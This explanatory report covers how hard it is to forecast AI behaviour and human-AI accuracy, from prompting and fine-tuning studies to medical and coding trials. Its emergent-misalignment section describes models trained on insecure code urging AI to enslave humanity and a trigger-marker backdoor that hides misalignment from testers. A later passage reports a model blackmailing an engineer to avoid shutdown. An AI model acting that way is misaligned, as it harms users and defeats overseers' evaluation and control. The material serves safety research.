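Once a model is finished, the developer can test it directly instead of extrapolating. But a test measures what the model does with a particular prompt, and someone may later find a prompt that works better.

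In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues tested a 2022 version of GPT-3 that had received extra training to follow instructions. When they added the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the model's answer, the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a result. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set. One sentence more than quadrupled the model's MultiArith score without any change to its weights. The figures don't show how well the original GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would have done.

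OpenAI could have tried the sentence before release if anyone had thought of it, but experiments on smaller models would not have helped much. Wei and colleagues list this method as one that worked only at GPT-3's full size. They also found that a related method, showing a model worked examples with the reasoning written out, had no advantage over ordinary prompts until models reached about 100 billion weights. A developer who tried either method on a smaller model would have had good reason to drop it.

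Current models routinely write out their reasoning because developers train them to do it, and these word problems no longer challenge them. The example still matters for interpreting tests done before release, because a poor score shows that the testers did not get the model to do something, but a user still might. Users can also connect a model to other software, and customers can often train it further on their own data, which Ganguli and colleagues expected to make a model's abilities much broader and harder to predict.

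### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training can also change a model's dispositions. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant replied with code that contained a security flaw and did not tell the user about the flaw. None of the examples concerned ethics, politics or the relationship between people and machines.

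The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they went against what its developers and users would want. Some recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice or praised Nazis. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably a fairer estimate because they had not picked them for their striking results.

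A model fine-tuned on secure code stayed aligned. A model trained on the same insecure code also stayed aligned when the researchers changed the users' messages to say that the code was for a class on computer security. The change therefore depended on both the flaws in the code and the apparent purpose of the assistant that wrote it.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain marker appeared in the user's message. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time without the marker, but to about half of the selected questions with it. A pre-release tester who didn't know about the marker would have judged the model safe.

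There is some evidence that experts did not expect this. Before publication, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. They rated the real results highly surprising. Asking before publication is better than asking afterwards, when many will believe they had known all along. But rating a result as surprising is different from making a forecast, and a survey about one experiment can't show how well researchers foresee the effects of training in general.

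Other teams soon reproduced the effect in models of different families and sizes. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect occurs even when researchers restrict fine-tuning to a single rank-1 adapter, one of the smallest changes they can make to a model's weights. Researchers already knew that fine-tuning, even on harmless data, could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The newer effect goes further because the model produces harmful content that nobody asked for.

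Most explanations start from the variety of human writing. A model that has learned to continue text by many kinds of people has, in some form, the ability to write as a malicious character. Training it to slip flaws into a user's code may strengthen that character as a whole, because a malicious character fits the examples at least as well as a special rule about code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes two supporting findings. Wang and colleagues compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found "misaligned persona features", patterns that they could use to produce or suppress the bad behaviour. Another team instructed a model to be evil, then to be kind, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. They found that narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's activity in the direction of this difference, far enough to account for the behaviour.

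*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* objects to explanations that treat a model like a person. It proposes looking at how similarly the model internally represents the training examples and the later questions. If the representations are similar, training on the examples should affect the model's answers to the questions, even if the two look unrelated to us. The two accounts may be close, since a shared pattern for malicious writing would be one way for insecure code and talk of enslaving humanity to be similar inside the model. The similarity account has an advantage for forecasting because researchers can measure similarity before training.

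The damage from narrow fine-tuning is broad but uneven, so a model may go badly wrong on one question and answer the next one normally. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity as it read each test question, recorded before any fine-tuning, could be used to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Fitting such a predictor requires scores from models that have already been fine-tuned this way. A developer can use it to predict where a known kind of damage is likely to show up, but could not have used it in 2024 to foresee that fine-tuning on insecure code could have this effect.

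Even the size of the effect is uncertain. Researchers usually have another language model judge whether an answer is misaligned, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that the measured rate changes substantially if they score the same answers with a different judge or cut-off. The usual score can also count incompetent answers as malicious, because fine-tuning sometimes makes a model worse at everything. The paper therefore introduces a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and compares each harmful training set with a harmless one of the same type. Researchers do not yet know why narrow training has such wide effects.

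### Does good training spread as well?

If bad examples can spoil a model's behaviour in unrelated situations, good ones might improve it just as widely. Anthropic had reason to hope so, because in 2025 its researchers reported that models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional tests. In one test, a model working as an email assistant threatened to reveal an engineer's affair when the engineer was about to shut it down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what the company tried in response.

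Almost all the examples meant to make Claude 4 harmless were ordinary chats, but the test had the model acting on its own with software tools. The researchers concluded that in this unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction in which machines turn on people. The finding that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude fits this explanation well.

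To reduce misbehaviour, the researchers trained the model on about 10,000 generated scenarios like those in the test, in which the assistant had an unethical way to reach its goal and did not take it. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, which surprised them because the examples were so similar to the test. When they changed the replies so that the assistant also discussed its values and its reasons for acting well, the rate fell to 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

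The model improved as much from 3 million tokens of apparently less relevant conversations as it had from 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble the test. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant, which had no goal of its own, gave thoughtful advice. The model trained on them also did better on a broader audit that covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's account of its intended character, the rate went back up to 19%.

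Training on documents about that account and on stories about AI characters who behave well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. When the researchers added descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety exercises, the model's behaviour in the tests improved faster, even though it never needed the tools.

Training on scenarios that resembled the test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not on the separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received some training of this kind and had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from the training examples it misbehaved much more often than its successor Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have rated the two about equally safe. This is the most important result for forecasting, because it shows that once a developer has trained a model on something close to a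 test, the score is little help in predicting how the model will behave elsewhere.

Anthropic found out which methods worked by trying them. Kutasov and colleagues call several of their results surprising and write that gaps in their understanding limit how far they can predict what the methods will do in new settings. Most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models from one company. They applied the methods to every Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but did not systematically study how the effects change with model size. There is no scaling law for these effects like the one for loss.

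Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results, in which one method's effects generalised and another's did not, but it suggests that the successes have not become routine. Lindsey lists anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment among the reasons for studying its internal workings, which implies that Anthropic can't yet do this reliably by other means.

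Fixes for well-understood problems may carry over more easily. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). The agents proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, checked its scores and tried again. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Developers can test such fixes quickly, so they don't need a theory of how training generalises. But all ten failures already had public benchmarks. The insecure-code experiment had no such starting point, because nobody had thought to test whether training a model to write insecure code would change its views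 on enslaving humans.

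## Why testing the model and the person separately does not predict the pair

Suppose a developer has measured how often a finished model answers a set of questions correctly (AI-alone accuracy) and also knows how often people answer them correctly without help (user-alone accuracy). The developer still needs to know user-AI accuracy, the share of questions that people get right when they use the model. Two large experiments, one with exam questions and one with medical scenarios, found that estimates of user-AI accuracy based on the other two figures can be badly wrong.

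### What the separate scores leave out

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 70% of the questions right and a person gets 50%, and that the person sees the model's answer and submits either that or their own. The pair's score could be anything from 20% to 100%. If the two never fail on the same question, they both get 20% of the questions right and disagree on the rest. The pair then scores 100% if the person always chooses the right answer when they disagree, and 20% if the person always chooses the wrong one. But if the person can answer only questions that the model also gets right, the pair can't score above 70%, however well the person chooses. The pair's score depends on which questions each gets right and how the person chooses, and the separate scores don't measure either.

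As in the milk example, the model may also give an answer in a real conversation it never gave in the test, because users leave out facts the tester included.

Statisticians say that two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Imagine two models that give medical advice. Model A answers at once, and model B first asks about anything that is missing. Some users describe their symptoms fully and others briefly. The table gives the share of users who get good advice, again with invented numbers:

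| | Full description | Brief description |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% |

Each figure is a sum of four parts:

result = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the user + interaction

The overall average is 75%. Model A's average is 5 points below that, and the average for full descriptions is 10 points above it. Adding these up gives 80% for model A with a full description, but the true figure is 90%, so the interaction is 10 points. Without an interaction, a developer could measure a few of the combinations and work out the rest by addition, but here the developer has to test them all. A benchmark normally supplies a full description, so it tests only the case in which model A does better, even though model B is the better product if most users write briefly.

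### Exam questions turned into conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured the accuracy of people alone, models alone, and people working with models on 396 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU. The questions covered mathematics at three levels, physics, and moral judgements about short scenarios. Paid participants answered three questions alone and then nine more with an unnamed chatbot, which ran on either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. Some participants, chosen at random, had to try each of the nine questions themselves before using the chatbot, while the others could use it immediately.

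Participants received $5 plus 10 cents for each right answer. They could talk to the chatbot however they liked, but they couldn't copy and paste the question, because Chang and colleagues wanted to imitate someone who has a question in mind and no text to paste. The published data contain 7,336 conversations, including some from pilot studies. The main results come from a study for which the researchers recruited 650 people.

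They tested the models alone in two ways. In the letter-only test, a format that several public leaderboards use, the model had to reply with just A, B, C or D. In the free-text test, it received the question and the options and could reply as it liked, and GPT-4o then extracted the answer from the reply. The last column of this table is for people who could go straight to the chatbot:

| Subject and model | People alone | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | People with the model |
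|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths, GPT-4o | 78% | 74% | 99% | 92% |
| High school maths, GPT-4o | 41% | 49% | 85% | 70% |
| College maths, GPT-4o | 28% | 44% | 73% | 52% |
| Physics, GPT-4o | 55% | 96% | 97% | 84% |
| Moral scenarios, GPT-4o | 73% | 80% | 72% | 79% |
| Elementary maths, Llama | 81% | 43% | 88% | 86% |
| High school maths, Llama | 45% | 30% | 64% | 62% |
| College maths, Llama | 40% | 30% | 41% | 46% |
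| Physics, Llama | 46% | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios, Llama | 79% | 31% | 49% | 72% |

On average, the model's letter-only score differed from the accuracy of users working with the model by 21 percentage points, and its free-text score differed by 10 points. A letter-only test stops a model from working through a sum before it answers, a restriction few users would impose, so about half of the 21-point gap came from an unrealistic test.

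The remaining errors went in both directions. On college maths, GPT-4o scored 21 points higher alone than people did with its help. On the moral scenarios, Llama scored 23 points lower alone than people did with its help, mainly because people were already good at these questions. A developer therefore can't correct an AI-alone score by subtracting a fixed amount.

Users also narrowed the difference between the models. In the free-text test, GPT-4o was 25 points ahead of Llama on average. Its lead was 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points among those who tried each question first. Chang and colleagues point out that this could affect decisions such as whether a small model that runs on the user's own device is good enough.

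Averages over a subject can hide larger errors on individual questions. Across questions, free-text accuracy and user-AI accuracy had a correlation of only about 0.45. Chance lowered this figure somewhat, because only a limited number of people answered each question. But Chang and colleagues calculated that the correlation would still have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if people with the model had performed just like the model alone. They then fitted a formula that used both separate scores:

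predicted user-AI accuracy = c₀ + c₁ × AI-alone accuracy + c₂ × user-alone accuracy

The predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with the results of people who tried the question first, and 0.63 with the results of people who went straight to the chatbot. Squared, these figures mean that the two scores together accounted for about 30% to 40% of the variation between questions. Adding an interaction term to the formula, such as the product of the two scores, might improve it. But no formula based on these scores can include what they don't measure, such as how often users leave out a number when they type a question.

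### How users changed the questions

A benchmark accurately represents real use if the person types the question almost word for word, the model answers it, and the person submits that answer. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the conversations and found that only 34% followed this pattern.

To see how errors arose, they looked at conversations in which a person got a question wrong even though the model had answered it correctly in all 50 free-text trials. There were more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o. The model gave the right answer in only 36% of them, so most of the errors did not come from people ignoring a right answer. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%. In most of these conversations, the person's first message did not closely rephrase the question. Often it was a related but ambiguous question that left out something essential, such as a figure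 in a maths problem.

Conversations also corrected errors. On some questions, a model working alone was right less than 10% of the time, but a person using it got the answer. In nearly half of these cases, the model gave the person the right answer, which suggests that the way the person asked helped. In others, the person noticed the model's mistake, especially with Llama, which made more mistakes. Among people who answered each question before using the chatbot, 54% of wrong answers became right afterwards, and 10% of right answers became wrong.

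The chatbot helped people on balance, but they often did worse than it could have done alone. People using GPT-4o were less accurate than the model answering alone in free text on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. With Llama, they were less accurate on 39% and more accurate on 44%.

### A simulated user trained on real conversations

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so Chang and colleagues also built a simulated user. They gave GPT-4o a question and told it to write the first message a person would send to the chatbot. After each reply, GPT-4o either wrote another message or submitted an answer.

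Without further training, this simulated user predicted real users' results less well than the free-text test of the model alone. Its results correlated with those of real users at about 0.4, compared with 0.49 for the free-text test of GPT-4o and 0.61 for that of Llama. The simulated user made too few of the mistakes that people make, so it greatly overestimated how well they would do.

The researchers then trained it on the real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. The correlation rose to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.65 for those with Llama. Its estimates for individual questions were still off by 15 to 17 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for the free-text test. For Llama, the correlation was only slightly higher than for the free-text test, which needs no data from people.

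The test questions were new to the simulated user, but its training data came from the same task, the same two chatbots and the same kind of participant. The experiment therefore shows that training on real conversations can make a simulated user more accurate, but not that a developer could use one to predict how people will do with a new model or on a different task.

### Skill at working with a model

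Some people gain more from a model than others. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed ChatBench to test whether the people who do best alone also do best with a model. They estimated how well each of 667 participants answered questions alone and with a model, adjusting for question difficulty. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.64 among the people whose solo ability was measured best. But even on a cautious estimate, 38% of the variation in the ability to work with a model was unrelated to solo ability.

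Riedl and Weidmann also scored people's messages for signs that the writer was thinking about what information the model had and what it still needed. The scores predicted how well people did with a model, but not how well they did alone. Testing the person and the model separately would therefore miss this skill.

After allowing for both abilities, the researchers found no sign that particular people gained unusually much or little on harder questions. However, they analysed the log-odds of a right answer, and an interaction that shows up in percentages can disappear on that scale. The result is still encouraging for forecasters, because part of what the separate scores leave out may be a fairly stable trait of the user. Researchers could use that trait in predictions, but they would have to watch people work with a model to measure it.

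Riedl and Weidmann also report in the same paper that people using GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. However, their AI-alone figures, 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama, match the scores on the letter-only test. On the free-text test, GPT-4o averaged about 87% over the 396 questions, which is higher than people scored with its help.

In an older experiment, people saw a model's advice with an explanation but could not reply to it. A later analysis found that, on every question the model got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. In ChatBench, people could question the chatbot, and sometimes got an answer that it had not given at first.

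### The Oxford medical trial

An exam question contains everything needed to answer it, but someone who feels ill has to decide what to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial led from the University of Oxford, tested 1,298 UK adults on ten invented medical scenarios. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that a patient in each scenario should consider.

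Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the medical conditions behind that choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the web before replying), or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service website.

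When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario and asked the same questions, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the people using a model.

The models were less accurate at choosing a course of action than at naming conditions. Alone, they were right in 56.3% of cases, and people using them were right in less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. This gap of about 12 points is much smaller than the gap for naming conditions, and it may be the fairer comparison. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favours whoever names more of them, and participants named only 1.33 on average. The choice between resting at home and going to hospital also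 matters more to a patient than the name of the disease.

### Where the right answers got lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see how much went wrong at each stage:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
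| In the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Of the models tested, Command R+ did worst when it had the full scenario and best in conversation, although the difference between the models in conversation could be due to chance.

Some of the loss between the first two rows occurred because users left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message lacked enough information to identify the condition. In 7 of those 16, the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, told Command R+ about stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong,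 study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, the model suggested indigestion.

The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the user gave more details. In two others, the model gave too much weight to a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. One model recommended part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation, though the participants were in Britain. Users also narrowed the discussion by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

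The larger loss came after the model had made a good suggestion. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations on average but in fewer than 34.5% of final answers, so at most about half of the people who saw a relevant suggestion can have included one. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions users named at the end, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

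Two people, when asked to explain their choices, appeared to have judged the model as they would a person, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another seems to have held back symptoms to test the model's suggestions against them. Some users did notice a model's mistake and steer it to the right conclusion.

### The same illness in different words

Two participants in the trial used GPT-4o for the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is dangerous bleeding around the brain. One described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down, and light that hurt the eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised resting in a dark room. The other described the "worst headache ever", with a stiff neck and trouble with light, and said it had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told this person to go to an emergency department. Bean told the New York Times that very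 small differences in wording matter a great deal.

The two messages differed in content as well as wording, which makes the example less clear. Only the second user mentioned the sudden onset, an important warning sign. Each message also received only one reply, so random sampling may have affected the result. But the first user's scenario also described a sudden headache, and GPT-4o reassured the user without asking how the pain had begun, so the outcome depended on whether a person with no medical training happened to mention the most important fact.

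A later study, *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (Xia, 2026), rewrote each of 400 real hospital cases in six styles, among them anxious, very polite, uneducated and medically well informed. All versions of a case contained the same key facts, including when the symptoms began. The accuracy of each of five leading models varied by less than 3 percentage points between styles. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available in late 2026, stayed between 97.9% and 99.1% accurate in Chinese and was about as steady in English.

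This suggests that strong current models don't change their diagnosis just because a patient sounds anxious or uses simple words, as long as the patient supplies all the facts. However, the cases were typical presentations of common conditions, and the models received each one in a single message. Xia cites work by Omar and colleagues in which patients' style did affect the advice in conversations, and suggests that it did so by influencing what the model asked next. A person's way of writing may matter mostly because it affects which facts the model gets.

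### Exam scores and simulated patients

Developers often rely on medical exam questions to judge whether a model is ready to give health advice. Bean and colleagues tested models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that covered the same conditions as their scenarios. The models usually passed, but their exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the models scored higher on the exam questions than their users did on the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a condition, but fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer in the matching scenario.

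The researchers also repeated the trial with simulated patients. They told GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, in 300 conversations in total. The simulated patients did better than real people on both tasks, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right course of action in 57.3%.

The simulated patients were also far too uniform. On the course of action, all ten were right or all ten were wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. The researchers also checked whether the scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were hard for people. If the simulation had reproduced the differences between scenarios exactly, a line fitted through the results would have had a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action and between −0.17 and −0.01 for the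 conditions, so a developer would have learned almost nothing from the simulation about which conditions users would miss.

Like the untrained simulated user in ChatBench, these patients were too competent. A language model with a scenario in its context is good at passing on the relevant parts, which many people failed to do. Researchers have since built simulated users meant to behave more like real ones.

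### Would real patients do better?

Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on AI in medicine at Stanford University, told the New York Times that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about an invented scenario. Real patients know where it hurts and have more reason to keep asking. They may also be frightened, and they don't have the written summary of symptoms that the participants were given. They could do better or worse than the participants did.

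In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 real conversations in which people asked chatbots about health, and found that these users also left out context and asked leading questions. The study doesn't show how often such conversations led to bad decisions. Participants in the Oxford trial were acting, but that can't easily explain why those with a model did no better than the control group, since the control group was acting too.

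ChatBench has a similar weakness, because its participants answered for small rewards and worked on questions they had not chosen. Its main results also come from multiple-choice questions, whereas much real use is open-ended.

Better tests of the model alone could reduce the need for experiments with people, but only partly. In ChatBench, letting the models answer freely halved the average error with little extra effort. In the Oxford trial, however, the models alone could already answer in their own words about conditions, and the gap between them and their users was still about 60 points. To close it, testers would have to give the model the kinds of incomplete messages people write, and they would still not know which suggestions people would act on.

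### Would newer models close the gap?

The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now obsolete. This is a common problem. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of papers that evaluated language models and found that the median paper tested models well behind the best available at the time, and that the lag was growing. It did not rerun any of the experiments, and it warns that testing an older model does not by itself make a finding wrong.

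More medical knowledge could hardly have helped the models name conditions in the Oxford trial, because they already did so in about 95% of cases when tested alone. They had more room to improve at choosing a course of action, and newer models may still have trouble with this. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that GPT-5.5, released in 2026, and two other models answered many patients' questions about breathing problems well, but all three sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was.

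Better conversation could help more. OpenAI told the New York Times that its current models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the model in the trial. More follow-up questions should reduce the loss from missing details, but they would do less for people who see the right suggestion and don't use it.

No one seems to have published a repeat of either experiment with current models, but a few studies come close. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems and, in some cases, many hours to solve them. The beginners' accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with access to several leading models of 2025. But the models alone often did better than the beginners who used them. On one benchmark, LAB-Bench, the models scored 60.5% alone, while people using them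 scored 42.2%. A 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI combinations also found that, on average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone.

On another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, people with models instead outscored the best model alone, 27.8% to 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is more valuable on open-ended problems. However, a few participants had found questions from this benchmark online, which may have helped them.

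Trials with medical students have also had mixed results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a model chose the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. Unlike most members of the public, medical students have some idea of which findings to give a model. But in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a small pilot trial, teams of students treating simulated injuries were neither faster nor more accurate with a model. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose a wrong answer. Observers suspected that badly written prompts and too much trust in the model were the cause, but they didn't measure either.

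Google tested a system that does more to guide the conversation. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built an agent that asks people about their situation before a doctor's appointment and helps them list questions. Its users rated their preparedness at 73.8%, compared with 62.0% in the control group. Feeling prepared is different from making the right decision, so the study doesn't show that the agent would have helped in the Oxford scenarios. Clinicians also preferred the agent to the control, but their ratings did not correlate significantly with users' ratings, so even expert reviews of the conversations were a poor guide to which people would find them useful.

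## How well people forecast the effect of AI assistance

Experts have been wrong about whether a model will help or harm the people who use it, even though this is easier to predict than how accurate those people will be with it. Trials of similar products have also had very different results.

### Better than the person, or better than both

Whether AI assistance helps depends on what the result is compared with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper calls the result augmentation if the pair does better than the person alone, and synergy if it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. If a person scores 60%, a model 80% and the pair 75%, there is augmentation but no synergy,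 and using the model alone would give the highest score.

To combine experiments that used different kinds of score, the researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g:

g = (average result of the pair − average result of the baseline) / standard deviation

Augmentation is the pair's gain over the person working alone, and synergy is its gain over whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. Across 370 results, the average effect size (g) was 0.64 for augmentation (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) and −0.23 for synergy (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, then, AI helped the person, but the pair did worse than the better partner alone.

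These averages are a poor forecast for any particular case, because nearly 98% of the variation in synergy came from real differences between experiments and not from chance. Two features of the experiments explained some of it:

| Type of experiment | Average synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
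| AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

The gain for creative tasks is estimated from only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between creative tasks and choosing tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines an idea, which the person can supply, with the routine work of filling in details, which the AI can do. In most of the choosing tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer.

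How good people were at the task compared with the AI mattered more. One set of experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for rejecting the AI's answer, and will sometimes reject a correct one.

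As a rule of thumb, forecasters should expect a person working with a better-performing AI to score somewhere between what each would score alone. This will apply to more tasks as models improve, but the rule has exceptions in both directions. On ChatBench's moral questions, people did worse with the much weaker Llama than alone, and the Oxford patients gained nothing from models that were far better than them at naming conditions.

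### Feedback and practice

The experiments in the meta-analysis end in mid-2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, so few can have involved a chatbot. About 85% of the results concern choices from a fixed set of options. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that participants typically came for one session, had no practice and worked through about 30 cases without finding out whether their answers were right. This gave them little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

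Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants received the correct answer after each case. Berger and colleagues estimated an average synergy of 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider where the AI also explained its advice, with estimates of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. An explanation may sound convincing whether or not the advice is right, and feedback lets people find out which explanations to believe. This could be why Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference overall.

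The evidence is thin, because the figure for explanations with feedback comes from 24 results and no experiment randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The studies with feedback may therefore have differed in other ways. But if Berger and colleagues are right, a one-session experiment can get the direction of an effect wrong for people who will use a tool for months, provided that they find out when the tool was wrong. Many people won't find out. For example, a person who asks a chatbot about a headache and then feels better may never learn whether the advice was sound.

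### What software developers expected and what happened

The best-known test of people's forecasts comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in software projects that averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

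Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for it. If so, the developer could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The effect is the change in completion time:

effect = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

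A negative figure means AI saved time. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to forecast the result, and offered most of them up to $50 for accuracy.

| | Change in time with AI allowed | Time for a task that takes one hour without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
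| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

On average, both the developers and the experts forecast a speedup, but AI assistance slowed the developers down. The experts' forecasts were further off than the developers'. The study had 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Most other ways of analysing the data also showed a slowdown.

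The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, as their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, and weeks of using it did not correct them. They lacked the feedback they needed, because a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it.

The experts may have relied too much on earlier experiments. Becker and colleagues cite two in which AI made developers 21% and 56% faster, both on artificial tasks. In the second, developers wrote a very basic web server, which probably resembles much of the code in a model's training data. A developer who has spent five years on a project has much less to gain from a model that wasn't trained on it.

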